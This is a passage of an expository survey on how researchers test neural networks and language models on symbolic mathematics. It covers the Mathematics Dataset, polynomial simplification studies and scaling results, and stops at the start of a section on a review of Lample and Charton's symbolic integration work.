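# Algebra, Calculus and Differential Equations as Tests of Language Models

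## Why mathematics beyond arithmetic is used as a test

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and it answers a question by making such predictions one after another. It learns algebra from examples rather than programmed rules, so researchers test what mathematics it can do by setting it problems and marking the answers. Early tests mostly used sums and products of whole numbers. By 2019 researchers were also testing networks on symbolic mathematics, which means exact work on expressions that contain variables, such as expanding a pair of brackets or finding an integral.

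### Scores and competence

A benchmark is a set of problems with a marking rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, the task is to write a short answer, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score directly measures only how often a model's answers match the right ones. Psychologists who design tests use the term "construct validity" for whether such a score is also good evidence about the phenomenon.

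A model's score on a mathematics test may not predict how well it does on other problems. AIME, an American competition exam that students sit without a calculator, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model copes with larger numbers. The marking rule can also make a score less informative. *MATH*, a set of competition problems in algebra, calculus and other subjects, scores only the final answer. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as the main limitation of *MATH*, since a model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

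Competence here means the ability to apply a rule wherever it holds. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, people who know English grammar still lose track of sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, because their working memory is limited.

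In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence in a way that avoids disputed claims about what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By this definition, a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, however high its score, because it could not answer sums missing from the table. A network with a general method for adding could be competent even if no human adds that way.

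A test score can overstate or understate competence. A student may score well by cheating, or prepare well and score badly because of panic. Similarly, many models fail a problem when the prompt demands an immediate answer but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps first. A single percentage cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need problems that they can vary one feature at a time.

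### What arithmetic offers, and what it leaves out

Arithmetic is easy to test because every sum has one right answer, a computer can generate endless problems along with their answers, and the number of digits sets the difficulty. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all. They asked each model to write just the answer and counted it as correct only if every digit was right. For the 2025 models they tested, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Because the steps of long addition are well known, they could also trace many wrong answers to a particular slip, such as a missed carry.

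A test can vary difficulty in two ways at once. The benchmark in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) varies the length of the numbers from three to six digits and the number of operations from two to six, with 100 questions for each of the 20 combinations.

Arithmetic is a narrow sample of mathematics. It has no variables, so it doesn't include general statements such as (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, which holds for every value of x. It also requires little choice of method, since the standard procedure for long addition always works. Its answers are easier to mark, because a sum of whole numbers has essentially one written form. An algebraic answer can have many correct forms, such as x² + 2x + 1, (x + 1)² and x(x + 2) + 1, and the marker has the added difficulty of recognising them as equal.

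Word problems require a model to choose a method, but they also mix the skill of turning text into an expression with the skill of working on that expression. When the answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which skill failed. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) make this point in *ASyMOB*, which presents a benchmark of university-level symbolic mathematics. Their problems contain only symbols, apart from a line of instructions and assumptions.

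*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first broad attempts to go beyond arithmetic while keeping its advantages. Its questions are based on a school curriculum up to age 16 and span eight areas, from arithmetic and measurement to algebra, probability and the differentiation of polynomials. A program writes the questions, usually by choosing the answer first and working backwards, which keeps the difficulty under control.

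Saxton and colleagues argued for testing models on mathematics because its rules apply in many settings. Addition obeys the same laws everywhere and is a step in both multiplying numbers and adding polynomials, so a model that has really learned it should be able to reuse it. One of their examples defines f(x) = 2x + 3, g(x) = 7x − 4 and h(x) = −5x − 8, and asks for g(h(f(x))), which is −70x − 165. Each step is easy, but the model has to apply the functions in the right order and keep track of intermediate results. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one character for character. This kept marking as simple as in arithmetic, but it limited the test to questions with a single well-determined answer.

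### The objects of the tests

A polynomial is a sum of multiples of whole-number powers of a variable, such as 3x² + 2x − 5. The derivative of a function is its rate of change. The derivative of x² is 2x, so the curve of x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3. An integral of a function, in the sense used here, is a function whose derivative is the original function. Both x² and x² + 7 are integrals of 2x, because adding a constant does not change the slope, so mathematicians write the answer as x² + C, where C is any constant.

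A limit is the value that an expression approaches as its variable approaches some point. The fraction (x² − 1)/(x − 1) is undefined at x = 1, where it becomes 0/0, but it approaches 2 as x approaches 1. A series is a sum of infinitely many terms, and it can also have a limit. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 2.

A differential equation is an equation that contains at least one derivative of an unknown function. In the equation y′ = y, where y′ is the derivative of y, the unknown function equals its own rate of change. The solutions are y = Ceˣ, one for each constant C. The simplest differential equations, such as y′ = 2x, are integration problems.

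Elementary functions are the polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions of a first calculus course, and anything built by combining them, such as x·sin(x) + log(x). Magner (2015), in *What is integration in terms of elementary functions?*, recalls a classical theorem of Liouville which shows that the integral of e^(−x²) is not elementary, meaning that no formula built from these functions expresses it. The integral still exists, and statisticians use it constantly to find areas under the bell curve.

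### One function, differentiated and integrated

Differentiating x²eˣ requires no decisions. The product rule multiplies the derivative of each factor by the other factor and adds the results. Since the derivative of x² is 2x and eˣ is its own derivative, this gives 2xeˣ + x²eˣ, or eˣ(x² + 2x).

To integrate the same function, one first has to find a method. Integration by parts works. It is the product rule run in reverse, and it trades one integral for another:

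∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

The solver chooses which part of the expression to call u. With u = x² and dv = eˣ dx, the formula gives x²eˣ − ∫ 2xeˣ dx. The remaining integral is simpler than the first, because the power of x has dropped from 2 to 1. A second round, with u = 2x, turns it into 2xeˣ − 2eˣ. Putting the pieces together gives

∫ x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) + C

The opposite choice, u = eˣ and dv = x² dx, is also valid, but it leads to (x³/3)eˣ − ∫ (x³/3)eˣ dx, where the remaining integral is harder than the original. The formula doesn't show which choice makes the integral easier.

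Integration is hard, but the answer is easy to check by differentiating it. For example, eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) is an integral of x²eˣ because its derivative is eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) + eˣ(2x − 2), which simplifies to x²eˣ.

The gap in difficulty between differentiation and integration grows with the size of the problem. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, note that differentiation is always possible and very fast even for huge expressions, while a function picked at random may have no integral that can be written with the usual functions, as is the case for exp(x²) and log(log(x)). The complete description of the Risch algorithm, a general procedure for integration, takes more than 100 pages.

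They also saw a reason to expect that a neural network might do well at integration. An expression of the form yy′/√(y² + 1) strongly suggests that the integral contains √(y² + 1), and neural networks are good at recognizing such patterns. A model could therefore score high in integration by recognizing patterns, even with a weak grasp of the rules. Differentiation gives less scope for this because the rules dictate every step, so it mainly tests whether a model can follow them through a long expression without a mistake.

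### Four terms, one integral

The remaining vocabulary concerns the relation between the problems a model learned from and the problems it faces in the test. The integral of k·cos(mx) is enough to explain all of it. The rule is

∫ k·cos(mx) dx = (k/m)·sin(mx) + C

and it holds for every number k and every m other than zero. The integral of 30cos(39x), for instance, is (30/39)sin(39x), or (10/13)sin(39x) in lowest terms.

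Lample and Charton trained a small transformer (the neural network design behind current language models) on millions of generated integrals. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) examined a sample of 200,000 sequences from its training distribution, which is the mixture of problems, and their relative frequency, from which the training examples came. Of the positive integers in the sample, 99.4% lay between 1 and 100, and only 0.096% lay between 1,000 and 2,000. The training examples therefore included many cosines with coefficients like 30 and 39 but hardly any with a coefficient of 1,500. A high score on new problems from the same distribution shows only that the network can solve problems similar to those it was trained on.

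Extrapolation is success on problems larger or longer than any seen in training. An example could be integrating 1,500cos(2,300x) when the coefficients in training stopped at 100, or integrating an expression with many more operations. Failure on such problems is ambiguous because a model might apply the cosine rule correctly but make a mistake when reducing 1,500/2,300 to 15/23. The failure would then reflect a weakness in arithmetic, an auxiliary factor in the sense of Millière and Rathkopf.

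A model is robust if it stays correct when a problem it has solved changes slightly and the same rule still applies. The network that Welleck and colleagues tested integrated 30cos(39x) correctly, but for 17cos(83x) it gave (1/17)sin(83x) instead of (17/83)sin(83x). The training data covered the range containing all four coefficients well, so unfamiliar size doesn't explain the error.

Whether a change is slight is partly a judgement. Shalyt and colleagues accept changing x²eˣ to x²e^(Fx), with F an unknown constant, because integration by parts still solves it after a small substitution. They reject changing it to x^(2B)eˣ because the integral then needs the incomplete gamma function, a special function (a named function outside the elementary family), and the solver would need a new technique.

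Compositionality is the ability to solve a combination of problems that a model can already solve separately. A six-layer network from 2019, trained only on this kind of mathematics, integrated 14cos(58x) and 46cos(84x) correctly, but gave sin(59x)cos(x) as the integral of their sum. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the network only had to add its two answers. Its error illustrates a failure of compositionality but does not establish a limit on later models.

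### The domains

Researchers have used or proposed at least seven domains for tests of this kind. Most can test any of the forms of generalisation above, depending on how the test builder varies the problems, so the last column gives the form that each domain tests most readily. A matrix, in the sixth row, is a rectangular grid of numbers.

| Domain | What the model must do | Generalisation it mainly tests |
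|---|---|---|
| Polynomial algebra | Expand, factorise, simplify or combine expressions, e.g. turn (x + 1)(x + 2) into x² + 3x + 2 | Extrapolation to more terms and higher powers; compositionality when one result feeds the next step |
| Differentiation | Apply fixed rules to every part of an expression, e.g. turn x²eˣ into eˣ(x² + 2x) | Compositionality, as functions sit inside other functions; extrapolation to longer expressions |
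| Integration | Choose a method and carry it through, e.g. turn x²eˣ into eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) + C | Robustness to changed coefficients; compositionality across sums |
| Differential equations | Find every function that satisfies an equation, e.g. y = Ceˣ for y′ = y | Compositionality, since algebra and integration are steps within one solution |
| Limits and series | Work out what an expression or an endless sum approaches, e.g. 2 for 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … | Robustness to added constants and to rewriting in an equivalent form |
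| Matrices | Carry out a long fixed procedure on a grid of numbers, e.g. multiply two grids | Extrapolation to larger grids |
| Number sequences | Infer a rule from a few terms and continue it, e.g. n² + 1 from 2, 5, 10, 17 | Extrapolation to later terms and to more complicated rules |

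## Polynomials and school algebra

Saxton and colleagues published their school questions in 2019 as the Mathematics Dataset, along with the program that generates them. Other groups then trained their own networks on the same questions, so their designs can be compared. The scores from 2019 to 2021 come from fairly small networks trained only on generated mathematics, so they do not show the limits of today's general language models.

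### How the dataset works

The program has 56 modules, each of which generates one type of question. The modules cover algebra, arithmetic, calculus, comparison, measurement, properties of numbers, polynomials and probability. The algebra questions involve solving linear equations, finding the roots of a polynomial or continuing a sequence. The polynomial questions involve expanding brackets, collecting terms, adding or composing functions, finding a value at a point or identifying a coefficient. The only calculus module covers derivatives of polynomials. Each module supplied two million training questions, for a total of 112 million.

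A program that chose every number at random would write many useless questions. Two linear equations with random coefficients rarely have whole-number solutions, and a long product is zero if any factor is zero. The program can avoid these problems by choosing the answer first. For example, it could start with x = 3 and y = −2, pick the left-hand sides 5x + 2y and 4x − 3y, and calculate that they equal 11 and 18. The question then gives the two equations and asks for x.

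The program also chains modules, so that the answer to one question becomes an input to the next. The simplest case is the composition of functions, as in the earlier example with f(x) = 2x + 3, h(x) = −5x − 8 and g(x) = 7x − 4. Working from the inside out gives

h(f(x)) = −5(2x + 3) − 8 = −10x − 23

g(h(f(x))) = 7(−10x − 23) − 4 = −70x − 165

Anyone who solves it this way needs −10x − 23 as an intermediate result, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

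A chain can also combine calculus with algebra. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, quote a question that defines r(g) as the second derivative of 2g³/3 − 21g²/2 + 10g, sets z = r(7), and asks for the factors of −zs + 6 − 9s² + 0s + 6s². The second derivative is 4g − 21, so z is 7 and the expression becomes −3s² − 7s + 6, which factorises as −(s + 3)(3s − 2). Under exact matching, the equally correct (s + 3)(2 − 3s) would score zero.

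The dataset has separate tests for interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation questions are new questions of the same types as those in training. Each time the program generates a question, it has at most a one in 100 million chance of producing any particular test question, so no more than about 2% of test questions should appear among a module's two million training questions. Extrapolation questions have larger numbers, longer sums or longer lists to sort than the training questions. The 15 extrapolation modules cover the eight areas unevenly. Six are arithmetic and only one, on the roots of larger polynomials, is algebra.

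### What the first networks scored

Saxton and colleagues compared a transformer with several recurrent networks, an older design that reads a question one character at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer processes all the characters together, and each position can use information from every other position. Later in 2019, Schlag and colleagues trained a larger transformer for twice as long. They also built a variant, the TP-Transformer, that adds a mechanism for representing a symbol's role, such as being part of a denominator.

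| Network | Parameters (millions) | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, best on interpolation | 26 | 58% | 42% |
| Recurrent, best on extrapolation | 39 | 54% | 43% |
| Transformer, Saxton and colleagues | 30 | 76% | 50% |
| Transformer, Schlag and colleagues | 44 | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer, Schlag and colleagues | 49 | 81.9% | 54.7% |

The longer training and the new design each added a few points to both the interpolation and extrapolation scores, but the gap between the two stayed at 26 to 27 points. Because the extrapolation tests are mostly longer and larger arithmetic problems, that gap shows little about how these networks would handle longer polynomials.

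The first transformer outperformed the recurrent networks by the widest margin on polynomials. It did markedly better at expanding, adding, composing and differentiating them, collecting their terms, and extracting a named coefficient. Saxton and colleagues guessed that a transformer does better than a recurrent network when several coefficients have to stay available at once.

Other results varied widely. All the networks were nearly perfect at rounding numbers and at identifying a particular digit of a number, such as the tens digit. Finding prime factors was among the hardest tasks. When asked to factorise 235,232,673, the transformer answered 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487. The correct factors are 3, 13, 19 and 317,453.

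Saxton and colleagues also tested the transformer on 40 questions from British mathematics exams for 16-year-olds, leaving out any that used graphs, tables or figures. It got 14 right, the equivalent of a grade E. It solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18, but factorised y² − 10y + 16 as (y − 2)(y + 4) instead of (y − 2)(y − 8). Some of the questions, such as making k the subject of m = √((k + 1)/4), did not belong to any module in the training data. The score therefore reflects both weak algebra and unfamiliar types of question.

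### Shallow tricks or intermediate results

Saxton and colleagues concluded that the networks did no real step-by-step manipulation of values and had learned "relatively shallow tricks". Their main evidence came from arithmetic. The transformer scored 90% or more on questions that only added and subtracted several numbers, and on questions that only multiplied and divided them. On questions that mixed all four operations with brackets, it scored about 50%. The answers had the same spread of values in all three kinds of question, so their size can't explain the drop. The researchers argued that the score fell because a network can work through a plain sum in parallel but has to find the inner values of a bracketed expression first.

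The networks also failed in some strange ways. They added up a row of ones correctly when there were six or fewer, but answered 6 when there were seven. Yet they could add seven assorted numbers such as −34, 53 and −936. One transformer gave 68 for "Calculate 17 * 4." and 69 when the full stop was missing.

Failures like these are good evidence that the networks hadn't learned a general method of adding, but weaker evidence that they stored no subtotals. Saxton and colleagues' explanations aren't quite consistent on this point. They suggested that a network fails on sums of ones because it computes subtotals and loses track of which is which when all the numbers look alike, but that it fails on sums with more terms than in training because it doesn't compute subtotals at all.

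In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) studied the internal representations of two networks trained on the dataset, a standard transformer and a TP-Transformer. A transformer represents each character of a question as a vector, a long list of numbers. If the vector at a plus sign encodes the sum of the numbers on either side, two questions with similar sums should have similar vectors at that sign. Russin and colleagues wrote about 200 questions for each of six patterns, such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, using single digits. They measured how closely the distance between two questions' vectors tracked the difference between their partial results.

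The correlation was about 0.31 in both networks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Comparing the vectors with the results of other operators in the same question gave lower correlations, 0.12 in the TP-Transformer and 0.17 in the standard Transformer. The networks therefore encoded partial results, mostly in the right places. But a correlation of 0.31 is modest, and it doesn't prove that a network used the information to reach its answer.

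The accuracy scores from the same experiment show how patchy the method was. The standard transformer was right on 98.5% of questions of the form (x₁ + x₂x₃)/x₄, but on only 38% of those of the form x₁ + x₂x₃, the same expression without the final division. A network that evaluated the expression by rule would not do worse when the division was removed. Saxton and colleagues probably went too far in denying that the networks manipulated values at all, but were right that they had no dependable procedure.

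### Which step goes wrong in a polynomial

Two studies from the same period trained networks only to rewrite polynomials. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) treated the task as translation from a polynomial in any form, such as (x(x + 1)) + 1, to the same polynomial in standard form, here x² + x + 1. They trained a recurrent network of the kind used to translate between languages, and made a separate set of 300,000 examples for each of six difficulty levels.

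| Operations | Constants | Variables | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, × | 0, 1 | 1 | 99.2% |
| +, × | 0, 1 | 2 | 97.4% |
| +, × | 0, 1 | 3 | 88.2% |
| +, × | 0 to 5 | 5 | 83.4% |
| +, ×, powers | 0, 1 | 2 | 85.5% |
| +, ×, powers | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 71.8% |

Adding one constant and one variable lowered accuracy by almost 14 points between the last two rows. Almost all the wrong answers were still well-formed polynomials, and between 18% and 64% of them, depending on the set, were wrong only in the numbers. Typically the network got the variables and their powers right but made the coefficients too small.

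Piotrowski and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of the test questions matched a training question except for the names of the variables. Removing these questions lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so this kind of overlap doesn't explain the high scores.

The second study shows more exactly where the numbers go wrong. Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021), in *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, trained transformers to write out every step of a simplification. One of their examples, with the variables renamed, is

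(2y²)(3y + 4) + (5x² + xy)(3x)(2)

Multiplying out the first product gives 6y³ + 8y², and multiplying out the second gives 30x³ + 6x²y. The last step adds the two and puts the terms in order:

30x³ + 6y³ + 6x²y + 8y²

They restricted the starting polynomials to sums of products so that each has only one correct sequence of steps, and a program can check every step. To mark a step, they subtracted the expected expression from the network's and checked whether SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly by programmed rules), simplified the difference to zero. This accepts a correct expression however it is written, which matching characters would not.

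On polynomials in one variable with coefficients of up to 60, the transformer got every step right in 98.9% of the test problems. With coefficients of up to 300, that fell to 83.5%. More than 80% of its errors with one variable came in the multiplication step. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that arithmetic was the cause, so they trained transformers on sums and products of four-digit and nine-digit numbers. Accuracy on addition quickly reached 99%, but accuracy on multiplication was still 1% or lower after two million examples.

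In another version of the task, the network did no arithmetic. It simplified (3x)(4x) to [3·4]x² and left the bracket for a calculator. For the larger coefficients, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 84.6% for the best ordinary network to 95.7%. For polynomials with more terms it rose from 79.5% to 89.5%, and for polynomials of higher degree it stayed at about 90%. Much of what looked like weak algebra was therefore weak multiplication, an auxiliary factor in the sense introduced earlier. Multiplication does not explain all the errors, because the networks still made a mistake in about one in ten of the problems with more terms.

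Writing out the steps did not make the networks more reliable, either. On the polynomials with more terms, a transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained to give only the final answer was right 89.8% of the time, while the one that wrote every step got the whole sequence right 76.3% of the time. The second standard is stricter, since a single wrong step makes the whole solution count as wrong. Still, the result makes it less likely that these networks failed mainly because they had nowhere to write intermediate results.

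### Larger networks on the same questions

If the 2019 networks were too small to learn the rules, larger ones should extrapolate better. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, using transformers of up to 400 million parameters. They generated the questions with the Mathematics Dataset's own program, which has a difficulty setting. At setting s, a module can generate roughly 10ˢ different questions. They trained the networks on settings 3 to 10 and tested them on settings 1 to 19.

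Larger networks did better at every level, including the levels beyond training. Henighan and colleagues measured this by the loss, a number that falls as a network gives more probability to the right answer. On the extrapolation questions the loss followed the formula

L = 0.28 + (N / 11,000)^(−0.16)

where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a hundredfold increase from 4 million to 400 million parameters lowers the loss from about 0.67 to 0.47. No increase would take it below 0.28, although a similar formula based on the amount of computation puts the floor at 0.14, so its exact height is uncertain.

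Networks of different sizes that had reached the same loss on the training questions did about equally well on the harder questions. Larger networks fit the training distribution better, and they extrapolated better only to that extent. If they had found a general rule that the smaller ones missed, they should have done better outside the training range even at equal training loss. However, accuracy declined smoothly beyond setting 10, and it would have collapsed there if the networks had only memorised answers.

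The scores inside the training range warrant more caution. Easy settings have so few possible questions that the networks saw many of them repeatedly, and Henighan and colleagues did not remove the interpolation test questions from the training data. The extrapolation questions did not overlap with that data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use programs to write algebra questions. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of problem generators for training and testing language models, has six for algebra, including polynomial equations. Networks trained specifically to rewrite polynomials have also become much better at it. In *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025), small transformers learned to break polynomials down into simpler ones. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable answers (here 30) instead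 of one. On average, their expressions were shorter than those from FullSimplify, the strongest simplifying command in the computer algebra system Mathematica, in two of the five settings and slightly to moderately longer in the other three.

General language models can write out their working before they answer, so researchers can test directly whether intermediate results are the obstacle. *Show Your Work* (2021) did this with a task modelled on one of Saxton's modules. The model had to evaluate a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, either directly or after writing down the value of each term.

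*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models, and with letters as well as numbers. It used 50 rules, each a chain of one to five operations such as adding, doubling and squaring. Models had to apply each rule either to digits from 1 to 9 or to the letters a and b. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of the single calculations right when given them separately, but only 27.5% when it had to give the result of a whole chain at once. It reached 97.2% when the prompt numbered the operations and asked for each intermediate result, so for numbers, at least, almost all the errors came from leaving out those results.

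The pattern reversed when the problems used letters instead of numbers. The same model scored 83.8% when it answered at once and 72.9% when it wrote out the steps. A likely reason is that the marking accepted any equivalent expression, so a model could answer by copying the structure of the rule, whereas a numerical answer requires every calculation. For example, if a rule says to add a and b, double the result and square it, a model can write (2(a + b))² straight from the instructions.

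Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from Alibaba, scored 99.8% with letters when the prompt supplied the steps and still scored 99.0% on the rules with five operations. These scores are too high for the test to distinguish Qwen3-8B from a better model. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning.

A more recent test resembles the row of ones, where the networks of 2019 lost count at seven. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 sums of a single repeated number, such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7, with up to 300 terms. Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was right at every length, which Patil and colleagues attribute to its turning the sum into a multiplication.

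The same seven models all had perfect scores on sums of up to 12 separate products, such as 6·7 + 5·3 + 8·4, but failed on sums of 30. Patil and colleagues call this a hard limit of the transformer design, because model size made no difference. Seven models are weak evidence for so general a claim, and a model that keeps a running total never needs to hold 30 results at once. The exact thresholds are also doubtful, because some of the reported scores, such as 17% and 67%, are impossible with the stated 50 problems at each level.

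## Symbolic integration by a trained transformer

The networks that simplified polynomials were learning a task with a known procedure, but integration requires the solver to find a method. In 2019, Lample and Charton, two researchers at Facebook, trained a transformer to integrate functions without giving it any rules of calculus. They treated the task as translation, with the function as a sentence in one language and its integral as a sentence in another. The network solved more than 90% of new problems of the kinds it had trained on, and on one test it solved more integrals than Mathematica. Most of the argument since then has been about how they made those problems.

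### Formulas as sequences of symbols

A transformer reads and writes sequences, so a formula needs a written form that leaves no doubt about the order of operations. Lample and Charton started from the expression tree, a drawing of a formula with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. In the tree for 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), a plus sign at the top joins 2 to a product, the product joins 3 to another sum, and that sum joins 5 and 2. They then wrote down each operation before the things it applies to, working from left to right:

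+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

This is prefix order. It needs no brackets because each operation takes a fixed number of inputs. The first plus sign takes the next two complete items, which are the number 2 and everything from the multiplication sign onwards.

A few conventions give every formula exactly one sequence. Operations have at most two inputs, so 2 + 3 + 5 means 2 + (3 + 5). The formula −x becomes −1 × x, and whole numbers appear as a sign followed by separate digits. The formulas 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 still have different sequences, and the notation doesn't show that they are equal.

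The training data also required random formulas. A program that decides with fixed probabilities whether to add another operation at each point will favour some shapes of tree, such as deep ones over broad ones. Lample and Charton gave every shape the same chance by counting the trees that each choice could lead to. For example, three operations with two inputs each can form five trees. After the top operation is placed, two operations remain, and there are two empty places below it. If the left place gets a number or variable, both remaining operations must go on the right, which can happen in two ways. If the left place gets an operation, the last operation can go in any of three empty places. The program therefore puts an operation on the left with probability 3/5. A coin flip would make each of the two trees with a number or variable on the left more likely than each of the other three.

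The formulas had up to 15 operations, drawn from the four of arithmetic and 15 functions, including exponentials, logarithms, square roots and sines. The leaves of each expression tree were either x or a nonzero whole number from −5 to 5. About 10³⁴ such formulas are possible, and the largest training sets had 40 million examples, so the network could not have memorised them all. Lample and Charton also simplified the formulas, for example by shortening x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 to x + 5 and replacing cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1, and they discarded meaningless expressions such as log(0).

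### Making problems together with their answers

No existing collection had millions of functions with their integrals, so Lample and Charton wrote three programs to generate them.

The forward generator produces a random function and passes it to SymPy, the computer algebra system, to integrate. If SymPy fails, the generator drops the function. One of its pairs is

x(x + 4)/(x + 2) → x²/2 + 2x − 4·log(x + 2)

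The division turns the function into x + 2 − 4/(x + 2), and each term has a familiar integral. The answer is longer than the problem, which is typical of forward pairs. The method is slow on large expressions and can only produce integrals that SymPy can find.

The backward generator starts from the answer. It produces a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the problem. Suppose the random function is x·tan(eˣ/x). The derivative of eˣ/x is (x − 1)eˣ/x², so the product and chain rules give

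tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ / (x·cos²(eˣ/x))

The network has to integrate this expression, and the correct answer is the much shorter x·tan(eˣ/x). Backward pairs tend to have long problems and short answers.

Some textbook integrals are very unlikely to come out of the backward generator. The integral of x³sin(x) is

−x³cos(x) + 3x²sin(x) + 6x·cos(x) − 6sin(x)

which contains 15 operations. To produce this pair, the generator would have to hit on exactly these terms, with the right coefficients, by chance.

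The by-parts generator fills that gap. It draws two random functions F and G, with derivatives f and g, and uses integration by parts:

∫ F·g dx = F·G − ∫ f·G dx

If the collection already contains f·G and its integral, the formula supplies the integral of F·g without any computer algebra system. Take F = x + √2 and G = tan(x), so that f = 1 and g = 1/cos²(x). Then f·G is just tan(x), whose integral is −log(cos(x)). If that pair is in the collection, the generator can add a new one:

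(x + √2)/cos²(x) → (x + √2)·tan(x) + log(cos(x))

The three methods gave data of very different shapes. The lengths below count the symbols in prefix order.

| Generator | Training pairs | Average length of problem | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |

### Scores on familiar kinds of problem

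Lample and Charton tested the network on 5,000 new problems from each generator. They checked whether its most probable answer was right. They also used beam search to get its 10 or 50 most probable answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right.

| Test problems | One answer | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Backward | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
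| By parts | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Counting an integral as solved if any candidate is correct is reasonable, since differentiating each candidate shows whether it is right. But this means the last two columns measure the network combined with a checker. The extra candidates add only one to three points for integrals, but they matter far more for differential equations.

The comparison with commercial software used 500 backward problems. With a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Mathematica solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The network solved 98.4% when allowed one answer and 99.6% when allowed fifty, usually in under a second. With three minutes per problem, Mathematica solved 84.6% and was still running on another 1.6%, so it could not have passed 86.2% even with unlimited time.

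One of the functions that defeated Mathematica was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)

The network gave the correct integral, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The polynomial under the square root equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and Mathematica also solved the integral once Lample and Charton rewrote the polynomial in that form. The hard part was recognizing the hidden square, and they had expected a network to be good at that kind of pattern recognition.

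### Training on one generator, testing on another

Lample and Charton also tested networks on problems from generators they had not trained on. The scores below allow fifty candidates.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

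The network trained on backward problems solved 99.7% of backward problems but only about a quarter of forward ones, and it failed on functions as simple as x⁵sin(x). When each network could give only one answer per problem, the backward-trained network's score on forward problems fell to 18.9%, and the forward-trained network's score on backward problems fell to 10.9%.

Lample and Charton attributed this to the length of the expressions. The integral is usually shorter than the problem in backward data and longer in forward data, and a network trained on only one kind learns that pattern as if it were a property of integration. They concluded that the apparent failure to generalise was "in fact a consequence of data generation" and that more varied training data would fix it.

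The last row of the table supports them on the remedy. But the rules of integration don't depend on the length of the answer, so a network that had learned them from backward data should have been able to integrate x⁵sin(x). Adding forward data improved the score on forward problems, which doesn't show how the network would do on problems from a fourth source. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) raised the same doubt in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, noting that training on all three sources may remove the bias or may only teach the network each set of patterns.

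One result does suggest that the network learned to do things SymPy could not, although SymPy had supplied every integral in its training data. SymPy solved only 30% of the backward problems. The forward-trained network solved fewer, 17.2%, but these included some that SymPy could not solve. One was x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x·tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x²tan(x) + x.

### Davis's review

Soon after the paper came out, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called the work an impressive accomplishment but thought the claim to outperform Mathematica was much overstated.

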